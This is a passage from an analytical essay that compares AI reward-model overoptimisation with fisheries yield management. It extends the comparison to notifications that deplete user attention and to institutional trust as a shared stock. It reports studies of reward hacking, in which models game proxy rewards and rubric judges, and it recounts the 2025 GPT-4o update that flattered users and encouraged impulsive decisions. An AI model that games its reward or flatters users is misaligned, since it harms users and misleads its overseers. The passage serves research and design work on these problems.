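The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. More training data for the proxy raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty did not, and in their tests it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

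Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used the peak as a constraint. They trained a small language model to write dialogue using two automatic scores, and judged the results by other measures of quality. For each score they found the "proxy point" beyond which quality declined. The best pair of points differed from the two found separately, because the scores were correlated. When they held the scores at this best pair and changed the original model as little as possible, they got better results than with ordinary training. Thresholds 10% lower or higher gave worse results.

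The proxy point therefore served as both target and limit, with no buffer between them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the method with a learned reward model and adds a buffer by estimating the point several times and using the most conservative estimate. If five independent estimates were each equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest would be too high only about 3% of the time.

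According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences, and selection among finished answers. Newer experiments show how much it can reduce quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) study models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses AI judges of creative writing, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a model trained for legal reasoning.

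| Experiment | Best measured quality | Later quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | 31.2%, near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | 67.5%, near step 200 | 46%, at step 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine, weak judge | 0.293, at step 200 | a quarter of the gain lost by step 450 |
| Raychev and colleagues, judge that reasons first | 803 Elo points | 501, at step 460 |
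| *Better Call Reward*, law | 50%, at step 15 | 33%, at step 45 |

On the usual Elo scale, a drop from 803 to 501 means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before deciding with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the immediate judges worked better as training signals in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Still, a margin based on a judge's error on ordinary answers could be too small for the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

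Most of these experiments measure "true" quality with another AI model, which may itself be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a strong judge was used in training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. Real quality may therefore peak earlier than measured quality does.

### Why a flat peak makes caution cheap

If a fleet fishes the logistic stock at x times the MSY rate, the stock settles at K(1 − x/2), and the yearly catch is

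MSY × x(2 − x) = MSY × (1 − (1 − x)²)

When the harvest rate is set below the one that maximizes the catch, the share of the catch lost is the square of the proportional reduction in the rate. A harvest rate of 0.16 instead of 0.2 is 20% lower, so the catch falls by (20%)², or 4%. The fleet lands 96 tonnes a year instead of 100, and the stock settles at 600 tonnes instead of 500.

The best-of-n formula is the same parabola, with the distance d in place of the harvest rate. The reinforcement learning formula has an even flatter peak. The gain at x times the best distance is x(1 − log x) times its maximum.

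| Share of the best intensity | Catch (tonnes) | Stock (tonnes) | Share of best gain, best-of-n | Share of best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 750 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 600 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 96 | 400 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 75 | 250 | 75% | 89% |

If the best n were 1,000, a designer who aimed for 80% of the best distance would generate about 120 answers and keep 96% of the gain. The comparison with fishing is an inference from the formulas. Caution in a fishery also leaves more fish in the water, but the gold score in these experiments doesn't measure any similar benefit.

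The loss is 4% only in the long run. In the first year at the lower rate, the fleet lands 80 tonnes from a stock of 500, a loss of 20%, and by the fifth year it lands about 90. For an agent that heavily discounts later rewards, the same caution would therefore reduce the discounted return by well over 4%.

The yield curve is flat near its peak only if the manager controls the harvest rate. A fixed quota set 20% below the MSY reduces the catch by 20%, and any quota above the MSY eventually empties the stock.

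Reward curves vary too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For example, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so more optimisation does no harm. With Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, quality was still rising at the last measurement, so stopping early would have given up real improvement. The legal model's accuracy had already started to fall by step 30 of 476, so stopping after 80% of the planned training would have avoided little of the damage.

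Aiming below the maximum loses little only if the designer knows roughly where the maximum is. A manager who overestimates the MSY rate by 50% and then fishes at 80% of the estimate is still 20% above the true MSY rate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a moderate amount of optimisation improves on the starting point even though full optimisation is catastrophic. The theorem does not show how to find that amount.

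Aouad and colleagues offer a partial guide to setting the KL budget, which in their model should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. If all the data are relevant, an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget. In their experiments, which used a large AI model in place of human raters, the growth in peak reward closely matched the prediction. Better data also loosen the limit in fisheries, where ICES's buffer shrinks as surveys improve.

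*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and that the loss in performance would probably be too large for the safety gained. This is right for tasks where true reward is still rising steeply with further optimisation. The loss is small near a flat peak, but the designer needs an independent measure of quality to know that the agent is there.

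### Whether a lower target can replace a limit

At a harvest rate of 0.16, the example stock settles at three times its limit of 200 tonnes. The real rate would have to be twice the intended one for the stock to settle at the limit. If the manager aims for 0.2, the real rate would only have to be 60% higher than intended. The lower target reduces the catch by 4%, but it protects the stock without requiring the manager to know where the limit is, which matters because estimates of limits are often poor.

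But a fixed target does not adjust when a stock is already in trouble. Northern cod had a cautious target, and Harris found that actual fishing mortality was at least double that target. Doubling fishing mortality would reduce the example stock from 600 tonnes to 200. The growth rate r can also change. If it fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a constant harvest rate of 0.16 would again leave only 200 tonnes and yield 32 tonnes a year, and no rule would require the manager to fish less.

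Another weakness of penalising a learning agent for leaving a reference policy is that the penalty restricts the agent's behaviour without measuring the resource. The legal model lost a third of its accuracy between steps 15 and 45, while its KL divergence from the original stayed below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had warned that a targeted change can greatly alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

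Under quantilisation, a harmful action can be at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With q at 0.5, its probability can at most double. But if the agent quantilises each decision separately, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 times as likely. Depletion usually happens through long sequences of ordinary actions, so a limit on each action offers little protection against it.

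A lower target makes emergencies rarer, but a limit is still needed when the harvest may greatly exceed the plan or the resource's growth may change. The lower target is needed too, because an impatient agent constrained only by a limit will run the stock down to that limit and hold it there.

### Margins on top of margins

Combining several kinds of caution can hide how much risk the designer has accepted. Suppose a manager estimates the example stock's size and growth rate, each with a σ of 0.20. The manager lowers each estimate by a 5% margin, which multiplies it by 0.72, and then fishes at 80% of the resulting MSY rate. If the original estimates are exact, the actual harvest rate is 0.083 and the long-run catch is 66 tonnes.

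Each margin on the estimates appears to carry a 5% risk, but if the two errors are independent, the chance of exceeding the true MSY rate with both margins applied is only about 1 in 1,000. A single margin set for a 5% chance would yield 86 tonnes. The fleet therefore loses 20 tonnes a year for a level of safety that nobody chose and that can't be seen from the separate margins.

One reply is that errors are often correlated. If the same faulty model inflates both estimates equally, the chance of exceeding the MSY rate rises to 1.4%, so the extra caution is less wasteful than it looked. Margins may also guard against different failures. A σ for survey error doesn't measure the chance that a proxy reward is wrong or that the ocean will change, so no single formula can combine all these risks.

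The designer can still set one target for overall risk and adjust the margins together to meet it. Overman and Bayati do this with a single weight on an impact penalty, which they raise after each harmful outcome and lower after safe ones. In a coding benchmark and a set of text-based games, the rate of harmful outcomes closely matched the chosen target. Their guarantee requires that enough caution eventually prevents harm, which may not be true of a depleted stock. The method also raises the weight only after harm has happened. For a resource that recovers slowly, the designer would do better to tune the margins in simulation, as fisheries scientists do when they test a harvest control rule, and to report the risk of the whole system alongside the reward lost to each margin.

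## User attention as a stock that recovers slowly

An agent that draws on people's attention needs to measure how much is left, but it isn't obvious what to measure. An app that sends notifications depends on the user's interest in its content, willingness to open messages, and permission to send them. Interest in a song may return after a day without it, while willingness to open messages may take weeks to change. Permission isn't a stock, because a stock renews itself. A user who has switched notifications off has to switch them back on, and leaving that user alone does nothing to bring this about.

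*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how frequent notifications from LinkedIn can bring users back within hours but, over a week or more, can tire them or lead them to switch notifications off.

### Interest that regrows during a break

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, treat recommendation as the management of a sustainable resource. They borrow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and their prey. Here the user's rate of visits, v, takes the place of the predators, and the user's interest, z, a number between 0 and 1, takes the place of the prey:

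dv/dt = −αv + βzv(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzv(1 − p)

On a fraction p of visits, the system suggests a break instead of showing content. The habit of visiting fades at rate α, and good content strengthens it at rate β. Interest regrows at rate γ (not the discount factor here), and δ sets how much interest each item uses up. The second equation is the logistic stock equation from earlier, with a carrying capacity of 1, minus a catch.

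Visits rise while interest is high, which depletes interest until visits fall and interest can recover. Visits fall some time after interest does, so traffic alone gives a late warning of depletion, just as landings alone do in a fishery.

The swings shrink over time, and the user settles at

z = α / (β(1 − p)) and v = γ(1 − z) / (δ(1 − p))

The share of breaks that gives the most visits is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if α is more than half of β. Whenever breaks help, substituting this share into the formula for z gives an interest of 1/2. The long-run visit rate is proportional to z(1 − z), the logistic growth curve, so a system that maximises visits takes the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) of interest.

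Suppose α/β is 0.25 and γ/δ is 16 visits a day:

| Share of visits that end in a suggested break | Interest in the long run | Visits per day | Items shown per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 14.2 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 0.625 | 67% | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The best share of breaks raises visits by a third but lowers the number of items the user sees by a third, because half the visits now end with a suggestion to rest. In this model, a platform that earns money per item shown would earn the most with no breaks, so it has no financial reason to conserve the user's interest.

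Interest also cannot collapse in this model. Without breaks, it settles at α/β from any starting point above zero, because a user who is losing interest visits less often. Only the habit can die out, if the content is too weak to sustain it or the breaks are too frequent. The model therefore provides a target for interest but no limit.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. The system tried break rates of 0, 5, 10 and 15%, predicted how often each user would visit at each rate, and fitted the equilibrium curve to those predictions. On 1,000 held-out users, the resulting policy raised long-run engagement by 6.0% over a system without breaks, and came within 1% of a policy based on the true dynamics. A simple rule that triggered a break once use passed a fixed threshold did less well, even with the best threshold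 chosen in hindsight, and did harm when the threshold was set slightly lower.

The test used real film ratings, but it simulated users' behaviour with a step-by-step version of the same equations. It therefore shows that the method can find good break rates if people behave roughly as the equations describe. Saig and Rosenfeld say that further work is needed to establish how closely people follow them.

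### Getting tired of one thing

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes its reward. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, add boredom. Each option has a satiation level s, which rises when the system shows it and fades when it doesn't:

s(t) = g × (s(t − 1) + u(t − 1)) + noise

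reward = b − w × s(t)

u is 1 if the system showed the option in the previous step and 0 otherwise. The constant g is the share of satiation that remains after one step, b is the reward when the option is fresh, and w sets how much satiation reduces the reward. For one of the options in their experiments, b was 10, g was 0.8 and w was 2. Without noise, showing this option repeatedly earns 10, then 8.4, 7.1 and 6.1, and eventually 2. If the system stops showing it, half the satiation fades in about three steps.

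Planning ahead can increase total reward even over three steps. Suppose song A always gives a reward of 1. Song B gives 1.75 when fresh, but each play lowers its reward by 0.5 in the next step and 0.25 in the one after. Greedily picking the best song at each step means playing B three times, for a total of 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing A in the middle gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. Liu and colleagues also prove that greedy choice loses no reward if all options are identical and there is no noise, because it then rotates through the options and lets each one rest.

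The algorithm first shows each option many times in a row to learn how fast users tire of it. Fishery managers face a similar problem when they can find the maximum yield only by overfishing. The repetition does little harm in the model because satiation always fades, but the model cannot represent a user who deletes the app during the learning phase.

### Twitter's 33-day test

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, tested a learned policy on real Twitter users. They start by observing that a system that maximises the immediate response will send every notification it can, because users can't open one they never receive and any harm comes later.

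They looked for this later harm in Twitter's logs. For each user, they counted how many notifications in a row the person had just opened or ignored, and compared the chance of opening the next one with that person's usual rate. In all six types of user, people were more likely than usual to open the next notification after a run of opens and less likely after a run of ignored ones.

This pattern doesn't prove that ignored messages cause people to ignore more. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends, which produces the same runs without any fatigue. The logs couldn't settle the matter, because Twitter had chosen what to send by fixed rules and had kept no record of the notifications it held back. They therefore added a correction, κ, for the fraction of the pattern they believed to be causal:

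corrected factor = 1 + κ × (observed factor − 1)

Suppose people who have ignored several messages open the next one 40% less often than usual. With κ at 0.2, the policy treats ignored messages as causing a drop of only 8%. With κ at 0, it treats them as harmless and sends every notification. For each type of user and each run length, the policy calculates how promising a notification must be for sending it to increase the total of present and discounted future opens.

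The test ran for 33 days, and each user stayed under the same policy throughout. The table compares each policy with Twitter's existing filter, which held back notifications that people seemed unlikely to open. The total opens column shows the change in notifications multiplied by the change in the open rate.

| Policy | Change in daily cap | Notifications sent | Open rate | Total opens (approximate) | Daily users |
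|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | +16.8% | −12.0% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| No filter | +1 | +22.1% | −14.4% | +4.5% | +0.46% |
| No filter | +2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +5.6% | +0.50% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.5% | −0.34% |
| Learned, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | +0.2% | −0.22% |

In fishing terms, notifications are the effort, opens are the catch, and the open rate is the catch per unit of effort. The number of daily users partly measures the catch, because anyone who opens a notification counts as a user that day. That number was highest under the policy that sent the most notifications, so a manager who judged by it alone would have removed the filter and raised the cap.

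O'Brien and colleagues preferred the learned policy with κ at 0.2, which sent less than the existing filter and still gained daily users. The results don't show which value of κ is right, because the three learned policies also had different daily caps.

Removing the filter lowers the average open rate even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the filter had been holding back the least promising notifications. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that users grew tired either. The number of people who allowed notifications would be better evidence. Without a filter, that number went from 0.08% above the baseline to 0.08% below as the cap rose, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Few people change this setting in any given month.

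A test that ends before a loss has fully developed can also get the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose extra notifications raise daily use by 0.5% at once, and fatigue eventually lowers it by 1%. Half of that loss occurs in the first 60 days, half of the rest in the next 60, and so on. A 33-day test would show an average gain of 0.33%, although the long-run effect is a loss of 0.5%.

### Measuring a loss that builds up over months

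*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way that Google's advertising researchers found to measure such losses. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads on the search page, which they call ads blindness. Comparing a group that sees more ads with one that sees fewer isn't enough, because the immediate effect of the extra ads is much larger than the slow change in behaviour and varies with the season and other changes to the site.

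Their solution is to show both groups the same thing after the experiment ends. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw before. This gives an answer only at the end, so they added a way to follow the change as it happens. One group sees the extra ads every day. A second group also sees them, but Google draws it afresh each day from people who normally get the standard page. If people in the fresh group click on 2% of ads and people in the long-exposed group on 1.8%, long exposure has cut clicking by a tenth. (These figures are invented.)

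In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, at roughly the same rate in all ten. A typical study lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues note that they had extremely little data, even at Google, because each study yields a single data point. Fisheries scientists have the same problem because they get only one new data point a year.

The measurements relied on browser cookies, and people who keep a cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues respond that ad quality predicted the size of the change, which would be unlikely if the change were an artifact of long-lived cookies. On smartphones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

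This is better evidence of depletion than Twitter's, but it may not be depletion of a stock. People also became more willing to click when the ads were good. They may simply have been learning what to expect, in which case showing fewer bad ads would help and a pause would not. The published models disagree about what a pause does:

| Model | What lowers the user's response | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
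| Saig and Rosenfeld | Each item shown | Time without content |
| Liu and colleagues | Repeats of the same item | Time without that item |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Ignored notifications | An opened notification |
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Poor ads | Better ads |

In Twitter's model, a period without notifications leaves the user's state unchanged. Pausing notifications, the equivalent of closing a fishery, would therefore not help such a user recover, and if a policy required recovery before sending more notifications, it would never send them. A designer has to find out whether users' attention recovers during a pause before copying a rule that relies on recovery.

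Facebook ran a test long enough to see usage recover. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), its analysts describe sending some users only a few notifications for a year. Their usage gradually rose again, and by the end they used Facebook more than people who received the usual number. A test that stopped after a month could well have made the usual number look better. The analysts attribute the gain to unprompted visits, which could mean that attention had recovered or that people had formed a new habit.

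Some notifications also add no engagement. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began to estimate how much each notification increases engagement, instead of the chance that someone clicks on it. A click prediction favors notifications to people who are likely to click, even if they would have opened the app anyway. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

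*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes two policies trained on one week of LinkedIn logs. Both were rewarded for visits and clicks, with a small penalty for each notification. The ordinary version sent 7.7% more notifications than the existing system, and weekly users fell by 0.7%. The other version, which used a pessimistic form of offline learning called conservative Q-learning, sent 1.7% fewer, and weekly users rose by 0.2%. The pessimism corrected errors in the agent's estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. Both versions could also have learned little from one week of logs about losses that take months.

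The most recent of these tests comes from ByteDance, whose video app Douyin has more than a billion users. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that decide whether to send a notification and when to consider the next one. Over 14 days, the system raised the number of days people used the app by 0.28% and reduced the number of people who revoked notification permission by 1.9%.

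That reduction slows the loss of permission only slightly. If 0.1% of users revoked permission every week and none came back, the app would lose 5.1% of them in a year, or 5.0% with 1.9% fewer revocations.

One training method that ByteDance compared gave an early jump in activity that later faded almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor decisions in the training data caused the fade, rather than tired users. Whatever the cause, a test that ended during the jump would have favoured the wrong method.

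### When people like the harmful version

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

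The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The doubts of Newfoundland's coastal fishers were similarly set aside while the official figures for cod looked healthy.

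OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This supports the lesson from Twitter and Facebook about short tests. It doesn't show that users' trust fell like an overfished stock, because OpenAI's account includes no measurement of trust before or after.

The episode also shows a gap in the stock model, because people may enjoy flattery and keep coming back for it. An agent that protected long-term engagement could measure a healthy stock while its users grew more dependent on the agent and made worse decisions. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on expert judgement even when the user tests look good. This resembles the rule in the United Nations agreement on fish stocks that missing data are no reason to delay action.

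### Daily caps

Twitter's system capped the number of notifications a person could receive in a day, with a separate cap for each type of user. Douyin's waits a minimum number of minutes after each notification or visit before sending another notification. Such caps are fixed quotas, which don't fall when the user's attention does. Twitter's cap was the same for two users of the same type, even if one had opened the last ten notifications and the other had ignored them.

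A cap also easily becomes a target. When Twitter removed the filter and then raised the cap by two, it sent about 7% more notifications, which means many users must have been receiving as many as the cap allowed. O'Brien and colleagues took the small gain in daily users and the apparent fall in permissions as a sign that the old cap was about right. But the fall was not statistically significant, and the gain was measured over only 33 days. A cap chosen this way is set at the harvest that looked best over about a month, with no margin for effects that didn't show up in that time.

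Caps do have the advantage of not requiring any measurement of the user. A buffered limit starts from an estimate, and estimates for a single person are poor. If someone opens 5% of notifications, an app has to send about 475 to measure that rate with a standard error of 20% of its value, the survey error assumed for the example fish stock. At five a day this takes about three months, and the notifications themselves may change the rate during that time. Grouping similar users gives better estimates but hides the individuals who are closest to switching notifications off.

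Platforms are starting to replace sudden cut-offs with gradual limits. PPC Land reports that Meta plans to penalise new notifications more strongly as a user receives more of them, especially similar ones in quick succession. The penalty changes gradually, like a harvest control rule, but it depends on how much the app has sent, not on how the user is coping. This is like managing a fishery by counting days at sea without estimating the fish stock. Twitter's learned policy is closer to a real harvest rule because it responds to what people open and ignore.

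Even that policy has no buffer, and its correction for causality makes it less cautious. Setting κ below 1 shrinks the estimated harm because some of it may not be causal. A precautionary designer unsure of κ would use the highest plausible value and assume that most of the harm is causal. In Twitter's test, the two higher values were associated with a loss of 0.2–0.3% of daily users. This is a rough estimate of the loss from caution over 33 days, and it excludes any later benefit.

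### Whether people should be managed like fish

A fisheries manager aiming for MSY wants to keep a stock at half its natural size. Saig and Rosenfeld's best policy similarly keeps a person's interest half depleted for as long as they use the app. One objection is that this comparison licenses exploitation. People's attention belongs to them and they need it for other things, and calculating the most a company can take indefinitely only makes the company more effective at taking it.

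Belgroun, Michel and Gandon's *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* lends some support to this objection, although it favours calling attention a common resource. They argue that people need control of their attention to run their lives, and that platforms use notifications and "likes" to provoke compulsive reactions. They cite French figures showing that between a quarter and a third of users consider their screen time excessive, and half have trouble reducing it. To the platform, a compulsive user looks like a healthy stock because the visits never drop, so a limit based on visits would never take effect.

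One reply is that people also call things resources in order to protect them, as they do with air and water. Belgroun and colleagues describe attention as a commons threatened by over-exploitation, and propose a tax on capturing it so that platforms would pay for some of the harm. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the science is settled. The science here is far from settled, since much of the health evidence they cite is correlational. It links screen time to problems such as poor sleep or anxiety, but anxiety may also lead people to use their phones more. Precaution can justify acting on such evidence, but it doesn't determine how high the tax should be.

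Defenders of the stock model can also argue that an agent that ignores depletion sends every notification it can. Google showed fewer ads once it had measured their long-term effect, and Facebook's analysts concluded that less disruption made people more satisfied. Users benefited from this even if the motive was commercial, but the benefit depends on their interests matching the platform's. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement is closely tied to well-being, but a chatbot's flattery can keep users engaged without making them better off.

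The best answer to the objection is to keep the limit but give up maximum yield as the goal. A designer can avoid exhausting users without trying to take as much of their attention as the limit allows, and can let them decide what the app is for. Unlike a fisheries manager, the designer can also ask users where their limit lies. Many apps already let users schedule their own reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld see this as a weakness, because people may choose a poor schedule, and would have an algorithm choose one that maximises engagement. If the purpose of the limit is to protect the user, the user's choice should take priority, even when the platform loses visits that the user could have sustained.

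## Institutional trust as a stock shared by many agents

Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, define institutional trust as the belief that institutions act as the public expects. Many organisations depend on this belief, and each can damage it for the others. People who distrust the tax office can't opt out of it the way they can switch off an app's notifications, so they may appeal more often, comply less, or avoid services that would help them.

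Surveys usually measure trust with a direct question. The American National Election Studies ask people how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and pollsters report the share who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so pollsters would need about 19,000 people in each of two surveys to detect a one-point drop. Even then, they wouldn't know which agency or computer system had caused it. Balepur and colleagues doubt that surveys capture trust accurately. Researchers can also watch whether people accept a service, but people also refuse services for reasons other than distrust.

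### Whether trust falls faster than it recovers

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers, and the bad news had far more effect. Slovic pointed out that accidents are visible, while safe operation is a long series of uneventful days. He also thought that distrust sustains itself, because people avoid the contact that might change their minds. That pattern would resemble depensation in a fish stock.

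The good and bad items were not matched in size, so the students may have reacted to how serious the events were. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found a similar imbalance in a British survey about genetically modified food, but people's reactions also depended on what they already thought of such food. Both studies asked people to predict their own reactions, and neither followed trust over time.

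*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner. A partner who had behaved selfishly could regain trust by behaving well for several rounds, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also lied. The experiment tested trust between individuals. If trust in institutions works similarly, hiding a faulty system could do more lasting damage than the fault itself.

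In the American surveys, the share of people who trusted the government fell from 77% in 1964 to 53% in 1972 and 36% in 1974, the year President Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. It reached 25% in 1980, rose to 44% by 1984, and was down to 21% in 1994. Trust fell fastest around Watergate, by more than 8 points a year. In the early 1980s it rose by nearly 5 points a year, faster than its average decline of about 3 points a year between 1964 and 1980, but the recovery stopped far below the 1964 level. Wars and the economy also affected trust, so a designer couldn't take a recovery rate for a model from these figures.

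### A model in which people can refuse help

Balepur and colleagues simulated a charity that distributes something like solar panels to a community of 15 households over 25 rounds of service. A learning agent decides how good a service each household gets. A household accepts with a probability equal to its trust, a number between 0 and 1, and then updates that trust:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8u + 0.2f)

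Here u is the average quality of the services the household has accepted, and f measures how equally services are spread among the household and its neighbours. Each round, trust moves halfway towards a score for how the household and its neighbours have been treated.

The study compared an agent that ignored trust, one that knew every household's initial trust, and one that estimated trust from which households accepted or refused. Each agent's reward combined service to households with resources saved, and a weight c between 0 and 1 set the importance of saving. The results are averages of five runs per setting, and each run used a new network of neighbours.

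When c was 0.75 or more, both the agents that ignored trust and those that knew its level learned to give everyone almost nothing, and they scored well while trust fell. With c at 1, an agent that does nothing gets the full score. With c at 0.5, the agents gave a few households poor service and the rest almost nothing, because the reward also counted how many households received anything.

Letting the agent know people's trust did not reliably help the community. With c at 0.5 and low initial trust, this knowledge improved the organisation's score but not fairness or trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the agent used it to skip households likely to refuse. At higher initial trust, it made outcomes fairer and raised trust, but left the organisation worse off.

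In most settings, the agent that had to estimate trust did better for the community than the agent that ignored trust. It distributed services more fairly and ended with more trust, but the organisation scored lower. Balepur and colleagues think this happened because the agent's conservative estimates discouraged extreme policies, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

"Conservative" here means close to the middle of the range. The agent first assumes a trust of 0.5, and one refusal lowers its estimate to a third, not zero. After every round, the published algorithm also adds equal amounts to its counts of acceptances and refusals, which pulls the estimate back towards 0.5. In a distrustful community that estimate is too high, whereas a fisheries buffer would use a deliberately low one.

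The settings also make trust hard to keep. The total service quality available in a round is 1, so households get at most 0.067 each on average. Even with perfect equality, the treatment score is only 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2, or about 0.25. By these formulas, average trust that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.27 or less within five rounds, whatever the agent does. Where the study reports that one agent produced more trust than another, trust often fell less under that agent.

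### A quota for service

Balepur and colleagues also tested an outside rule that required the organisation to serve at least half the households. The organisation's score fell by 0.5 if it served nobody, by 0.27 if it served seven of the 15 households, and not at all if it served eight. With c at 0.25 or 0.5, the rule made outcomes fairer and increased trust, and at 0.25 it also benefited the organisation.

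At high values of c, the rule lowered both fairness and trust. Without the rule, the organisation gave almost nothing to every household, which the study's measure counts as fairly equal. With it, some households received something and others received little. The quota counted only households served, so an agent could meet it while trust fell.

### When recovery is slow

The trust update cannot show what happens when trust is slow to recover, because it lets trust rise as fast as it falls. Suppose good treatment scores 0.6, and every tenth round something goes wrong and the score drops to 0.2. In the second column, trust still falls halfway towards a bad score but rises only a twentieth of the way towards a good one:

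| | Rises as fast as it falls | Rises a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Trust just before a bad round | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Trust just after a bad round | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Average trust | 0.56 | 0.37 |

A bad round does almost no lasting harm if trust recovers as quickly as it falls, but when recovery is slow, the next bad round arrives before people have got over the last one. An agent trained on the published update, which uses equal speeds, would therefore underestimate the harm from occasional failures.

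Unlike a fish stock, trust in this model also does not regrow by itself. It rises only if people are treated better than their current trust leads them to expect. If an agency suspends a faulty system without replacing it, the pause may stop further damage, but the model gives no reason to expect trust to return to its old level. Low trust also delays recovery, because a household with a trust of 0.2 accepts only one offer in five, compared with four in five at a trust of 0.8, and so has fewer chances to discover that the service has improved.

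### Limits that are safe one at a time

Balepur's community deals with a single organisation. Real agencies share the public's trust with others, and limits that would each be safe alone can add up to a collapse. In the example fish stock, suppose every fleet obeys a cautious harvest rate of 0.05:

| Number of fleets | Total harvest rate | Stock in the long run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 875 |
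| 4 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 250 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 |

No fleet breaks its limit, even when the fish run out.

Sharing a stock of trust also weakens each agency's incentive to be careful. Suppose an agency saves £1 million by automating its appeals, and the loss of trust costs it and nine other agencies £5 million in total, split equally. The agency bears only £0.5 million of that loss, so it still gains £0.5 million. Training its software to value the future more would not change this, because most of the loss falls on others. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar situation, in which a common resource shrinks as more groups draw on it but does not always run out.

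Trust may not be a single stock. People may distrust the tax office and still trust the fire service, just as a harvest rate that suits one fish population can ruin another. A total cap makes sense only for institutions where a failure at one lowers trust in the others, and researchers would have to test which institutions those are.

### Language models around a lake

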